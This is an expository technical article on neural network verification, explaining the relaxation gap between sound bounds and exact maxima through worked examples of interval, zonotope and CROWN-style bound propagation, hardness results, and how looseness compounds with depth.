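# The relaxation gap in neural network verification: how far sound bounds lie above the worst case, and what this means for certificates of transformers

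## What a verifier proves and what the relaxation gap is

Neural network verification aims to prove what a trained network does on every input in a given set. Interest grew after researchers found that image classifiers can change their answer when a picture changes by less than a person would notice, and as engineers began to consider networks for cars and aircraft. Testing does not rule out such failures, because the set of possible inputs is usually infinite and a bad input can lie very close to a good one. A verifier is a program that takes a network, a set of inputs and a statement about the outputs, and tries to prove that the statement holds for every input in the set.

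In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied 45 networks from an early prototype of a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes the speed and course of the aircraft and of a nearby intruder, and outputs advice either to carry on ("clear of conflict") or to turn. They wanted to prove, among other properties, that the advice is never "clear of conflict" when the intruder is close and on a collision course, which simulated encounters cannot establish, however many are run.

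For an image classifier, the set is typically a small box around one image, containing every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a fixed amount. Such a set is called a perturbation set, and the fixed amount is its radius.

Most claims of this kind reduce to one form, which Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, writes as g(x) ≤ τ for every x in X. Here X is the perturbation set, g is a single number computed from the network's output, and τ is a threshold. A specification with several conditions becomes several such problems. For example, Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Optimal Branching of Linear and Semidefinite Relaxations*, describe the acceptable outputs by linear inequalities and solve one maximization problem for each inequality.

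### Three numbers and three verdicts

The claim is true exactly when the largest value of g on the perturbation set is at most τ. That largest value is the exact maximum, M. It is usually unknown, and two computable numbers enclose it:

- the sound bound U, a number that a verifier has proved to be at least M;
- the attained maximum A, the largest value of g that a search has found at an actual input.

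So A ≤ M ≤ U. To compute the sound bound U, the verifier uses a relaxation, which replaces the set of outputs the network can produce with a larger, simpler set that contains it. The verifier then maximizes over the larger set. Enlarging the set cannot lower the maximum, so U is never below M. But the larger set also contains outputs that no input produces, so U is usually too high. The excess, U − M, is the relaxation gap. Since M is unknown, researchers can normally report only the measured gap, U − A, which equals the relaxation gap plus M − A, the amount by which the search fell short of M.

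As a toy example, take g(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) for x between −1 and 1, where ReLU (rectified linear unit) is the function max(0, z). This sum equals the absolute value of x, so M = 1. A verifier that bounds each term separately finds that each is at most 1 and adds the bounds to get U = 2, because it doesn't account for the fact that x cannot be positive and negative at once. The relaxation gap is therefore U − M = 1. If the best input a search finds is x = 0.9, then A = 0.9 and the measured gap is U − A = 1.1.

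What follows for the claim depends on where the threshold falls:

| Threshold τ | Comparison | Verdict | Is the claim true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | U ≤ τ | proved | yes |
| 1.5 | A ≤ τ < U | undecided | yes |
| 0.95 | A ≤ τ < U | undecided | no |
| 0.8 | A > τ | refuted | no |

In the two middle rows, the bound is too loose when the threshold is 1.5, and the search is too weak when it is 0.95. U and A alone are not enough to tell these two cases apart.

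The usual way to obtain a good A is an attack called projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts from a point in the perturbation set, often a random one, and computes the gradient of g with respect to the input, which measures how g responds to a tiny change in each coordinate. It then moves the input a short step in a direction that raises g. If the step leaves the perturbation set, the attack moves the input back to the nearest point inside, which for a box means clipping each coordinate to its allowed interval. PGD repeats these steps many times, often from several starting points, and keeps the highest value of g it finds. It can stop at a local peak and miss a higher one, so failing to find a counterexample does not prove that none exists.

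To give the gap a scale, Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, divides it by the output's range of motion, which is the exact maximum minus the exact minimum on the perturbation set. In the toy case the gap and the range of motion are both 1, so the gap is as large as the entire effect that the perturbation can have. Ataei calls any sound bound a "certificate". In a narrower sense, a certificate is a sound bound low enough to prove the claim in question, so U = 2 is a certificate for the threshold 2.5 but not for 1.5.

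### Margins and radii

Most papers on classifiers report lower bounds rather than upper bounds because they bound the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival class. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, count a network as robust at an example if the smallest margin, over all rivals and all inputs in the perturbation set, is above zero, so a lower bound above zero on that margin proves robustness.

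This is the same problem with the sign reversed. Let g be the rival's score minus the correct class's score. If U = −0.3 is an upper bound on g, then 0.3 is a lower bound on the margin, and the rival cannot win. An attack, which bounds M from below, bounds the smallest margin from above. The gap keeps its size. (Ties are a small nuisance: U ≤ 0 allows the two scores to be equal, whereas a margin strictly above zero does not.)

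Other papers report a radius. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, look for the smallest change to an input that alters the classifier's decision. A verifier gives a radius within which no such change exists, and a successful attack gives a distance at which one does. Bisection turns bounds on g into a radius by shrinking a trial radius when the proof fails and enlarging it when the proof succeeds. A ratio of two radii compares distances in the input space, so it is not the relaxation gap U − M, which is measured in output units. How the two relate depends on how steeply g rises near the edge of the set.

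### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is sound if every claim it marks as proved is true and every claim it marks as refuted is false. It is complete if it always reaches one of those two verdicts, given enough time. Katz and colleagues prove both properties for the procedure behind their solver. Anderson and colleagues describe a verifier that computes one relaxation and stops as "sound, but generally incomplete". It errs only by failing to prove true claims. A bound above the threshold is therefore not evidence that a bad input exists. Ataei points out that without some guarantee on the size of the gap, a user cannot tell a weak bound from a fragile model.

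Soundness in this sense is a mathematical property that a program can lose when it rounds numbers. Ataei therefore adds an explicit rounding allowance to the bounds.

### Why nobody simply computes the exact maximum

The obvious way to find the maximum for a ReLU network is to try every combination of positive and negative ReLU inputs. Once the signs are fixed, the network is linear on the corresponding part of the perturbation set, and standard linear programming quickly finds its maximum there. The largest of these maxima is the maximum over the whole set. However, n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ combinations, and the collision avoidance networks have 300 ReLUs each, which gives up to about 10⁹⁰. The solver of Katz and colleagues avoids checking most of these combinations separately, but Weng and colleagues note that verifying one data point on a network of that size can still take a few hours.

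Better programming will not remove the problem entirely. Katz and colleagues argued that deciding whether any input in the set has an output that satisfies given linear constraints is NP-complete. NP-complete problems are among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and most computer scientists believe that no algorithm solves all instances of them in polynomial time.

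Their argument builds a network out of a logic puzzle known as 3-SAT, which asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses, each an "or" of three variables or their negations. With 1 for true and 0 for false, one ReLU is enough to evaluate a clause with entries q₁, q₂ and q₃:

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃).

For each clause, y is 1 if at least one entry is true and 0 otherwise. The sum of y over all clauses equals the number of clauses exactly when an assignment satisfies every clause. Computing the maximum of this sum over all such assignments would therefore solve 3-SAT.

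But network inputs vary continuously, so every variable can be one half. The entries of each clause then add up to 1.5, and every clause counts as satisfied in any puzzle. Katz and colleagues added more ReLUs to force the inputs close to 0 or 1. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) found that this part of the proof did not quite work, and that the other half lacked a bound on how many digits a violating input might need. They repaired both, so the theorem stands, and they showed that the problem is already hard for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output.

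A verifier has to prove that no violating input exists, which is the opposite of the claim in the theorem. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, show that this version is coNP-hard, the counterpart of NP-hard for negated claims, for one hidden layer and any perturbation set that contains an open region. The difficulty therefore does not come from an awkwardly shaped set. One violating input is enough to refute the verifier's claim, and anyone can check it by running the network. But a proof has to cover all inputs, and nobody knows a general way to keep such proofs short.

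Even an approximate maximum, which would be enough for many purposes, is hard to guarantee. Weng and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the size of the smallest decision-changing perturbation within a factor of about ln n for every network with n neurons. They measure this radius by the sum of the absolute changes. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) show that approximating the maximum itself within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. A multiplicative guarantee is a severe standard, though, because an algorithm that meets it must distinguish a maximum of zero from a tiny positive one.

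The relaxation gap is a difference, so a construction by Soltanalian is more informative about it than results about ratios. The construction turns a 3-SAT formula with m clauses into a network with one hidden layer whose exact maximum over continuous inputs is one third of the largest number of clauses that any assignment satisfies. By an older theorem, it is NP-hard to distinguish formulas in which all clauses are satisfiable from those in which at most nine tenths are. The corresponding networks have a maximum of m/3 in the first case and at most 3m/10 in the second. A fast sound method that always kept its relaxation gap below m/30 could distinguish the two cases and would therefore solve an NP-hard problem. Unless P = NP, every fast sound method has a gap of at least m/30 on some networks of this family, and this unavoidable gap grows with the size of the network.

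These results all concern the worst network, and trained networks may be easier to verify. Soltanalian proves in a technical report that the worst cases remain hard even after a little random noise is added to every weight and bias, under a standard assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. Their hardness therefore does not depend on exact coincidences among the weights, which training would hardly ever produce. Soltanalian also notes that the theorem does not show typical trained networks to be hard. Size seems to matter a good deal in practice. The enumeration method that Froese, Grillo and colleagues analyse takes time that grows like the width of the network raised to the power (ℓ − 1)d, for ℓ layers and d input coordinates, and under a common hypothesis no method does essentially better in general. A language model has hundreds of input coordinates for each word, compared with five in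 total for the collision avoidance networks.

### The parts of a transformer

The networks discussed so far alternate affine layers with ReLUs. An affine layer multiplies its input vector by a weight matrix and adds a bias vector, Wx + b. ReLUs then act on each coordinate of the result. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, contain several other parts. Ataei describes them for GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019.

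A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each by a vector. In the small version of GPT-2, the vector has 768 coordinates and passes through 12 blocks. Each block adds to the vector the outputs of 12 attention heads, and then the output of a small feed-forward network with two affine layers and a smooth variant of the ReLU between them. These additions are called residual connections.

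Layer normalization comes before each of the two additions. It subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates from each coordinate, divides by their standard deviation (with a small constant inside the square root to avoid division by zero), then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and adds a learned bias.

Attention is the part that moves information between tokens. Each head applies three affine maps to the normalized vectors and so obtains a query, a key and a value for every token, each with 64 coordinates in GPT-2 small. To update token i, the head compares the query qᵢ with the key kⱼ of token i itself and of every earlier token, which gives the scores

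sⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √64.

The softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₗ exp(sₗ).

The head outputs the weighted average of the values, Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ, and another matrix maps this average back to 768 coordinates. After the last block and a final layer normalization, another linear map turns the vector into a score for every possible next token. The difference between two of these scores is a margin, and a verifier can use its negative as g.

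A verifier needs no relaxation for an affine layer on its own, or for a residual connection, which is also affine. A ReLU has one bend, so splitting on the sign of its input leaves two linear pieces. An attention head multiplies queries by keys, turns the results into weights with exponentials and a division, and multiplies the weights by values. All these quantities vary with the input, and splitting on signs no longer reduces the problem to linear pieces. Ataei proves that finding the exact maximum is NP-hard even for a single head when its inputs vary in boxes.

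## How bounds are computed for one layer

Fast verifiers work through a network one operation at a time, using bounds on each operation's inputs to compute bounds on its outputs. The methods differ mainly in what they record about each neuron, and the information they leave out makes the final bound looser.

A network with two inputs and two ReLUs is enough to show this. The inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie in [−1, 1], and the network computes

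z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂,

y₁ = ReLU(z₁) and y₂ = ReLU(z₂),

g = y₁ + y₂.

These are the first steps of a longer example in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* by Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019). The network is so small that checking the signs of z₁ and z₂ gives the exact maximum. If both are positive, g = 2x₁, which is at most 2. If only one is positive, g equals that one, which is also at most 2. If neither is positive, g = 0. So M = 2, and every input with x₁ = 1 reaches it, because (1 + x₂) + (1 − x₂) = 2 for any x₂. The exact minimum is 0, so the range of motion is also 2.

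### Intervals

Interval bound propagation (IBP) stores a lower and an upper number for each neuron. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe an interval by its centre c and half-width r when it enters an affine layer. The layer's output intervals then have

centre Wc + b and half-width |W|r,

where |W| is the weight matrix with every minus sign removed. The absolute values are there because the worst case for one output neuron moves each input in whichever direction helps. An input with weight −3 and half-width 0.1 can raise the output by 0.3, exactly as an input with weight 3 can. For a single neuron fed by independent inputs, the resulting interval is exact.

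ReLUs are even simpler to bound because the function never decreases. The smallest output comes from the smallest input and the largest from the largest, so the input interval [l, u] becomes [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. Applying the function to both endpoints works for any increasing function, such as the sigmoid.

In the example, both inputs have centre 0 and half-width 1. All entries of |W| are 1, so z₁ and z₂ have centre 0 and half-width 2, which puts both in [−2, 2]. After the ReLUs, y₁ and y₂ lie in [0, 2]. Adding these intervals gives [0, 4], so U = 4 and the relaxation gap is 2, as large as the width of the output's true range.

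Each neuron's interval is as narrow as it can be here. The input (1, 1) makes y₁ equal to 2, and (1, −1) makes y₂ equal to 2, but no input does both. The pairs (y₁, y₂) that the network can produce fill a triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), while the two intervals together allow every pair in the square around it. The bound of 4 comes from the square's corner at (2, 2), which is included because the intervals don't reflect that both neurons depend on the same inputs.

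Gowal and colleagues avoid this loss in the last affine layer of a classifier by merging that layer with the claim before they compute the bound. Suppose the correct class has score 2y₁ and a rival class has score y₁, with y₁ in [0, 2]. Separate intervals allow the rival's score to be 2 while the correct score is 0, so they cannot rule out a lead of 2 for the rival. If the verifier subtracts the two formulas first, the rival's lead is −y₁, which is never above 0. Merging requires no extra computation, but it does not reduce the loss in earlier layers.

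### Zonotopes

Affine arithmetic keeps some of the missing information by writing each quantity as a constant plus a weighted sum of noise symbols ε₁, ε₂ and so on, each of which can take any value in [−1, 1]. A symbol that appears in the formulas of two neurons has the same value in both, so the formulas record how the neurons move together. The set of joint values the formulas allow is a zonotope, the image of a box under an affine map. *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) presents DeepZ, a verifier built on this representation.

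Here x₁ = ε₁ and x₂ = ε₂, so

z₁ = ε₁ + ε₂ and z₂ = ε₁ − ε₂.

Affine layers only add and scale such formulas, so they cause no error apart from rounding. For instance, the sum z₁ + z₂ is 2ε₁, which lies in [−2, 2], whereas interval arithmetic would give [−4, 4].

At a ReLU, the verifier first reads off the interval [l, u] of the input z from its formula. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU passes z on unchanged, and if u ≤ 0 it outputs 0. Neither case needs a relaxation. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable, and no weighted sum of the existing symbols reproduces the bend. DeepZ encloses the graph of the ReLU between two parallel lines and adds a new symbol for the position between them:

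y = λz + δ + δ·ε_new, with λ = u/(u − l) and δ = −ul/(2(u − l)).

Other slopes are also sound, but Singh and colleagues prove that this one minimizes the area of the parallelogram between the lines. The new symbol belongs to this neuron alone. The formula keeps the part of y that varies linearly with z and treats the rest as independent noise, although the input determines it.

With l = −2 and u = 2, the slope is λ = ½ and δ = ½, which gives

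y₁ = ½ε₁ + ½ε₂ + ½ + ½ε₃,

y₂ = ½ε₁ − ½ε₂ + ½ + ½ε₄,

g = ε₁ + 1 + ½ε₃ + ½ε₄.

The largest value is 1 + 1 + ½ + ½ = 3. This improves on 4 because the ε₂ terms cancel.

The remaining gap of 1 comes from ε₃ and ε₄. On the edge x₁ = 1, where g attains its maximum, reproducing the true ReLU outputs requires ε₃ = x₂ and ε₄ = −x₂. These values always sum to zero, but the zonotope also allows ε₃ = ε₄ = 1, which puts both ReLU error terms at their maximum at once.

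Intervals sometimes give a tighter bound than zonotopes. The smallest value of the zonotope formula for g is −1, while the interval method gives 0, since a sum of two ReLUs cannot be negative. The zonotope bound is negative because the lower of the two parallel lines, y = ½z, is negative whenever z is. Both lower bounds are sound, so a verifier can compute both and keep the higher one.

### Lines traced back to the input

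Linear bound propagation does not require the two lines to be parallel. The standard version is CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. The verifier DeepPoly (Singh and colleagues, 2019) performs essentially the same analysis. Salman and colleagues point out that DeepZ and Fast-Lin, an earlier method by Weng and colleagues, both use parallel lines.

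For an unstable ReLU on [l, u], the upper line has to be at least 0 at z = l and at least u at z = u. The lowest line that meets both conditions passes through the points (l, 0) and (u, u). It rises by u over a distance of u − l, so

y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l) = [u/(u − l)]·z − ul/(u − l).

The line joining the ReLU's values at z = l and z = u has slope u/(u − l) and intercept −ul/(u − l), which is positive because l is negative. The ReLU is convex, so it stays below this line between the endpoints. The line is furthest from the ReLU at the bend, z = 0, where the error equals the intercept. On [−2, 2] the bound is y ≤ ½z + 1, which is 1 too high at zero.

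The lower bounds y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z both hold. Together with the upper line, they enclose a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), the smallest convex region that contains the graph. But CROWN and DeepPoly each keep only one lower bound, y ≥ az, where a can be any number from 0 to 1. Singh and colleagues explain that keeping two could make the number of constraints grow rapidly as the analysis moves through the network.

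To bound the output, the verifier works backwards by substitution:

1. It starts from the output written in terms of the last ReLUs. In the example this is g = y₁ + y₂.
2. For an upper bound, it replaces each y that has a positive coefficient by its upper line and each y that has a negative coefficient by its lower line. Here both coefficients are 1, so g ≤ ½z₁ + 1 + ½z₂ + 1.
3. It replaces each z by its affine formula and collects terms. Here ½(x₁ + x₂) + ½(x₁ − x₂) + 2 = x₁ + 2.
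4. If more layers lie below, it repeats the last two steps until only the network's inputs remain.
5. It maximizes the resulting linear function over the perturbation set. For a box with centre x⁰ and radius ρ, the maximum of a·x + c is a·x⁰ + ρΣ|aⱼ| + c.

The maximum of x₁ + 2 on the box is 3, so U = 3, as for the zonotope. The verifier has to substitute back to the inputs to get this bound, because x₂ cancels only when both z₁ and z₂ are written in terms of x₁ and x₂. If it stops after the second step and inserts the largest values of z₁ and z₂, it gets ½·2 + ½·2 + 2 = 4, which is the interval bound.

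This method loses the same information as the zonotope. At (1, 1), z₁ = 2 and the line for y₁ is exact, but z₂ = 0 and the line for y₂ has its largest error, 1. At (1, −1), the errors are swapped. At (0, 0), both z's are zero and both lines have their largest error, so x₁ + 2 gives 2 while the network outputs 0. Each line depends only on the interval of its own z, and the bound adds the errors. Replacing the single lower line with the full triangle would not lower the bound.

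Terms in a shared input can also cancel completely. For ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) on [−1, 1], separate interval bounds gave 2, while the exact maximum is 1. The two upper lines are ½x + ½ and −½x + ½, which add up to 1, so the bound equals the exact maximum.

This method requires the bounds l and u for every ReLU. In the example, they follow directly from the input box. Deeper in a network, CROWN computes them one layer at a time, treating each z as the output and tracing it back to the input in the same way. It then draws the lines for the next ReLUs. Looser intermediate bounds widen the triangles built on them, which is one way looseness grows with depth.

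The same method works for smooth functions of one variable, such as tanh. Where the tanh curve bends downwards, any tangent lies above it and the chord between the endpoints lies below it. Where the curve bends upwards, the tangent lies below it and the chord above. If the interval contains both, Zhang and colleagues use a line through one endpoint that is tangent to the curve on the other side of zero, and they find the point of tangency by bisection. Softmax and products depend on several variables, so bounding them takes more than a pair of lines.

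### Choosing the lower slope

The upper line of a ReLU is fixed, since any other valid line lies above it on [l, u]. The lower slope a is free, and CROWN chooses it to minimize the area between the line az and the ReLU. This area is ½(1 − a)u² + ½al², which is smallest at a = 1 if u ≥ |l| and at a = 0 otherwise. DeepPoly also minimizes the area but uses a = 0 when u = |l|.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much this helps by comparing CROWN with Fast-Lin, which gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one. On a network with seven layers of 1,024 neurons, trained on the small colour photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset, the average certified radius for changes to each pixel rose from 0.00134 with Fast-Lin to 0.00169 with CROWN, a 26 percent increase. On a four-layer network for handwritten digits, it rose by 21 percent. CROWN took about twice as long in both cases.

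However, area is a local criterion with no direct connection to the final bound. In the example, u = |l| = 2 for both neurons, so a = 0 and a = 1 give relaxations of equal area. CROWN's rule sets a = 1 and obtains g ≥ z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁, hence a lower bound of −2. DeepPoly's rule sets a = 0 and obtains a lower bound of 0, which is the exact minimum.

α-CROWN, which Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Fast and Complete*, replaces the rule with optimization. It gives each unstable neuron its own slope α between 0 and 1 and carries these slopes through the back-substitution as variables. The result is an upper bound U(x, α) that is linear in x for any fixed α. The method then looks for

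min over α of [max over x of U(x, α)],

and for a lower bound it maximizes the smallest value of the corresponding lower function. The inner problem over x has the closed form of step 5, so the program can differentiate the bound with respect to α and improve the slopes by gradient descent, moving any slope that leaves [0, 1] back to the nearest end. Every choice of α within that range gives a sound bound. The optimizer can therefore stop at any time, or get stuck, without making the result invalid.

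In *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, LeCates and Wu (2026) make clear when the slopes matter. An upper bound on the output uses the lower line of a ReLU only where back-substitution gives that ReLU a negative coefficient. In the example both coefficients are positive, so α-CROWN leaves U at 3. Changing one sign shows the effect. For ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂), whose exact maximum is also 2, the upper bound is

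½(x₁ + x₂) + 1 − α(x₁ − x₂) = (½ − α)x₁ + (½ + α)x₂ + 1.

Its maximum over the box is |½ − α| + (½ + α) + 1. CROWN's rule sets the slope α to 1, which gives a bound of 3. Gradient descent lowers α to ½, where the bound is 2 and the gap is zero.

If l and u are fixed for every ReLU, even the best α cannot give a tighter bound than a linear program that uses the full triangles. Xu and colleagues get past this limit with α-CROWN. The values of l and u come from separate back-substitutions with their own slopes, and α-CROWN can optimize all of these slopes together. This shrinks the triangles, which the linear program takes as given, while improving the final bound.

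LeCates and Wu point out that joint optimization adjusts every slope only to tighten the output bound, so a gradient step can loosen an intermediate bound, which may make more neurons unstable. Their tool, Luna, always uses the tighter of the new bound and the best earlier one, which is sound because both bounds are sound.

### Costs and current tools

Gowal and colleagues estimate that IBP takes about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network, because each affine layer needs one multiplication by W and one by |W|. For m layers of n neurons, that is on the order of mn² operations.

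A zonotope has one coefficient per neuron for each noise symbol. An image with 784 pixels starts with 784 symbols, and each unstable ReLU adds one more, so an affine layer late in the network may have to transform thousands of coefficients per neuron. If most ReLUs are unstable, the total number of operations grows like m²n³ for a network with m layers of n neurons. DeepZ took 133 seconds on average for a network with 88,500 hidden units.

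CROWN also takes on the order of m²n³ operations, according to Zhang and colleagues. Tracing all n neurons of one layer back through k earlier layers takes k multiplications of n × n matrices, at about n³ operations each, and the verifier has to do this for every layer. For four layers of 1,024 neurons, this is roughly 4,000 times as many operations as IBP needs, ignoring constant factors. CROWN is still practical, and Zhang and colleagues report that it takes about a minute on a single processor core for networks with more than 10,000 neurons. α-CROWN repeats the computation at every gradient step.

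| Method | Lower bound on g | Upper bound on g | Order of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact values | 0 | 2 | exponential in the worst case |
| IBP | 0 | 4 | mn² |
| Zonotope (DeepZ) | −1 | 3 | up to m²n³ |
| CROWN, lower slopes 1 | −2 | 3 | m²n³ |
| DeepPoly, lower slopes 0 | 0 | 3 | m²n³ |
| α-CROWN | 0 | 3 | m²n³ per gradient step |

In practice, the tools combine these methods. Luna first runs IBP to find the ReLUs whose input cannot change sign. These need no relaxation, so Luna keeps their interval bounds. It then uses back-substitution to tighten the bounds of the remaining, unstable ReLUs. Users can skip this step and draw all the lines from the interval bounds. This variant, CROWN-IBP, is faster but gives looser bounds.

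The most widely used implementation of α-CROWN is auto_LiRPA, a Python library. The verifiers α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT are built on it. When LeCates and Wu wrote, these two had taken the top two places in the last two editions of VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for neural network verifiers. According to *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021), the library runs on GPUs and handles convolutional, residual and recurrent networks as well as transformers.

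Luna is a newer implementation in C++. LeCates and Wu compared it with auto_LiRPA on 11 benchmark sets from VNN-COMP 2025, with 20 gradient steps for both tools. On ordinary processors, Luna was faster on average on all 11 sets. Its output intervals were narrower on five, equally wide on four and slightly wider on two. The largest reduction in width was about 10 percent, so the two tools compute nearly the same bounds, as expected since they use the same method. The comparison measures the distance between each tool's lower and upper bounds, not how far either bound lies from the exact extremes. Luna also supports fewer operations than auto_LiRPA and does not support softmax.

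The tools also handle rounding differently. DeepZ replaces every coefficient in its formulas with a tiny interval and rounds the ends outwards, so its bounds remain sound on a real computer. Luna uses ordinary floating-point arithmetic, and LeCates and Wu state that its guarantees, like those of other leading tools, hold only up to rounding error.

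## How the error grows from layer to layer

In the two-input example, bounding one layer of ReLUs added an error of 1 with lines and 2 with intervals. Bounding a deep network repeats this step at each layer, starting from bounds that may already be too wide. How quickly the error compounds depends on the method. IBP adds error even at affine layers, where linear bound propagation adds none. Both methods get looser at ReLUs when the incoming intervals are too wide, and both add up worst cases that no single input can produce together.

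### A new box at every layer

Suppose that each layer rotates a point (x₁, x₂) by 45 degrees:

z₁ = (x₁ − x₂)/√2 and z₂ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2.

The inputs fill the square [−1, 1]². The first rotation turns this square into a diamond whose corners lie at ±√2 on the axes. IBP stores only one interval per coordinate, so it replaces the diamond with the upright square around it, which has half-width √2 and twice the diamond's area. The next layer rotates this larger square, including the corners that no input reaches, and IBP again encloses the result in an upright square. The half-width grows by a factor of √2 with each layer.

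| Layers | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact half-width | 1 | √2 | 1 | √2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| IBP half-width | 1 | √2 | 2 | 2√2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

Eight rotations by 45 degrees make a full turn, so the network returns its input unchanged. The exact maximum of the first output is 1, and IBP's bound is 16. The relaxation gap is therefore 15, which is 7.5 times the width of that output's true range.

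This becomes a real ReLU network if we add suitable biases and put a ReLU after each layer. The first layer adds 16 to both coordinates after the rotation. Every later layer subtracts 16 from its inputs, rotates, and adds 16 again, which amounts to a rotation with bias (16, 16 − 16√2). Even IBP's inflated intervals for the ReLU inputs stay between 0 and 32, so every ReLU passes its input on unchanged and needs no relaxation. Each final output lies in [15, 17], but IBP's interval is [0, 32]. The gap is still 15, although the ReLUs add no error.

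Back-substitution is exact here because the verifier multiplies the eight matrices before it uses the input box. Their product is the identity, and the first output becomes x₁ + 16, with maximum 17. *Verified SHAP* (2026), a paper on provable explanations of network outputs, gives the general rule that linear bound propagation introduces no error for compositions of linear functions.

Numerical analysts call IBP's problem the wrapping effect, which they know from programs that enclose the solutions of differential equations step by step. Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues (2024), in *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again*, showed that the effect is much worse in high dimensions. They studied layers that apply random orthogonal maps, which are rotations and reflections, to n coordinates. IBP's intervals grow by a factor of about √(2n/π) per layer. The exact intervals grow by this factor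 only once, however many layers there are, because a composition of orthogonal maps is itself orthogonal. With 1,024 coordinates the factor is about 25.5, so after three layers IBP's intervals are about 650 times too wide.

For networks without activation functions, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, give both half-widths in closed form. If every input has half-width ε, the output half-widths are

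exact: |W_L ⋯ W₁| ε and IBP: |W_L| ⋯ |W₁| ε,

where the bars remove the minus signs from a matrix and ε stands for a vector with ε in every entry. The exact formula multiplies the matrices first, so terms of opposite sign can cancel. IBP removes the signs first. In the rotation example, two paths lead from x₁ to the first output of the second layer, with weights ½ and −½. They cancel, but IBP counts them as ½ + ½.

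Mao and colleagues prove that IBP is exact for every input box of a two-layer network if and only if no input and output have paths of opposite sign between them. Non-negative weights meet this condition but severely limit what a network can compute. Networks with negative weights can also meet it, but if no weight is zero and the two layers together map d inputs to d outputs, only 2d − 1 of the d² signs in the combined matrix can be chosen freely. At random initialization, the ratio of the exact width to IBP's width falls exponentially with depth.

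The evidence from trained networks is less clean because they contain ReLUs. Krukowski and colleagues compared IBP with affine arithmetic on image classifiers, at points near the boundary between two classes. They estimated the true output range from 1,000 random inputs, which can only underestimate it. On the medium and large networks for handwritten digits, affine arithmetic came close to this estimate, while IBP often gave the vacuous interval from 0 to 1 for a class probability. Some of that difference arises at the ReLUs. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) illustrates that IBP drops the relation between an unstable ReLU's input and its output. On [−w, w], IBP therefore allows the input −w together with the output w, a pair that affine arithmetic excludes.

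### Wide intervals make bad lines

Linear bound propagation avoids the wrapping effect at affine layers but still needs an interval for each ReLU's input. On [−w, w], the upper bound is the line ½z + ½w, which is w/2 above the ReLU at z = 0. Doubling the interval's width doubles this error.

If the interval has centre c instead of 0, the ReLU is stable while w ≤ |c|, and the error is zero. For larger w, the largest error of the upper line is

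(w² − c²)/(2w).

Just past the threshold where a ReLU becomes unstable, each extra unit of half-width adds almost a full unit of error, and for very wide intervals it adds about half a unit. Wider intervals enlarge the errors at ReLUs that were already unstable and make some stable ReLUs unstable. These errors then widen the intervals of the next layer.

The strength of this feedback depends on whether the intervals come from IBP or from back-substitution. *BaB-prob* (2025), which extends linear bound propagation to random inputs, allows either. With IBP, the wrapping effect also affects the relaxation lines. If the values in the rotation network are shifted by 4 instead of 16, the true inputs of the ReLUs stay between 4 − √2 and 4 + √2, so every ReLU is still stable. But IBP's interval at the fifth layer has a half-width of 4√2 and runs from about −1.7 to 9.7. A verifier that uses this interval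 relaxes both ReLUs, and each upper line is about 0.83 too high at z = 4, the middle of the true range. With intervals from back-substitution, the verifier would not have needed to relax either ReLU.

Back-substitution doesn't always prevent loose bounds in one layer from loosening the bounds in later layers. In the earlier example with two ReLUs, the exact maximum of g is 2, but its best linear upper bound was 3 for every choice of lower slopes. Suppose the next layer contains ReLU(g − 2.5). This neuron is never active, but the verifier computes the interval [−2.5, 0.5] for its input and must treat it as unstable. The bounds on later layers must then allow for outputs up to 0.5, although the neuron's true output is always 0.

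A chain of simple blocks shows how fast the loop can run. Each block computes ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z), which equals z, so the values never change. Suppose the verifier's interval for z is [−U, U]. CROWN bounds the first term from above by ½z + ½U. Its rule sets the lower slope to 1 in this case, so it bounds −ReLU(−z) from above by z. The sum is

(3/2)z + ½U,

which reaches 2U at z = U. The next block therefore draws its lines on an interval twice as wide. After eight blocks, an input in [−1, 1] has an upper bound of 256, although the exact maximum is 1. If the verifier could draw all its lines on the true interval [−1, 1] and kept the same slopes, the bound would be about 50. The rest of the increase comes from the feedback.

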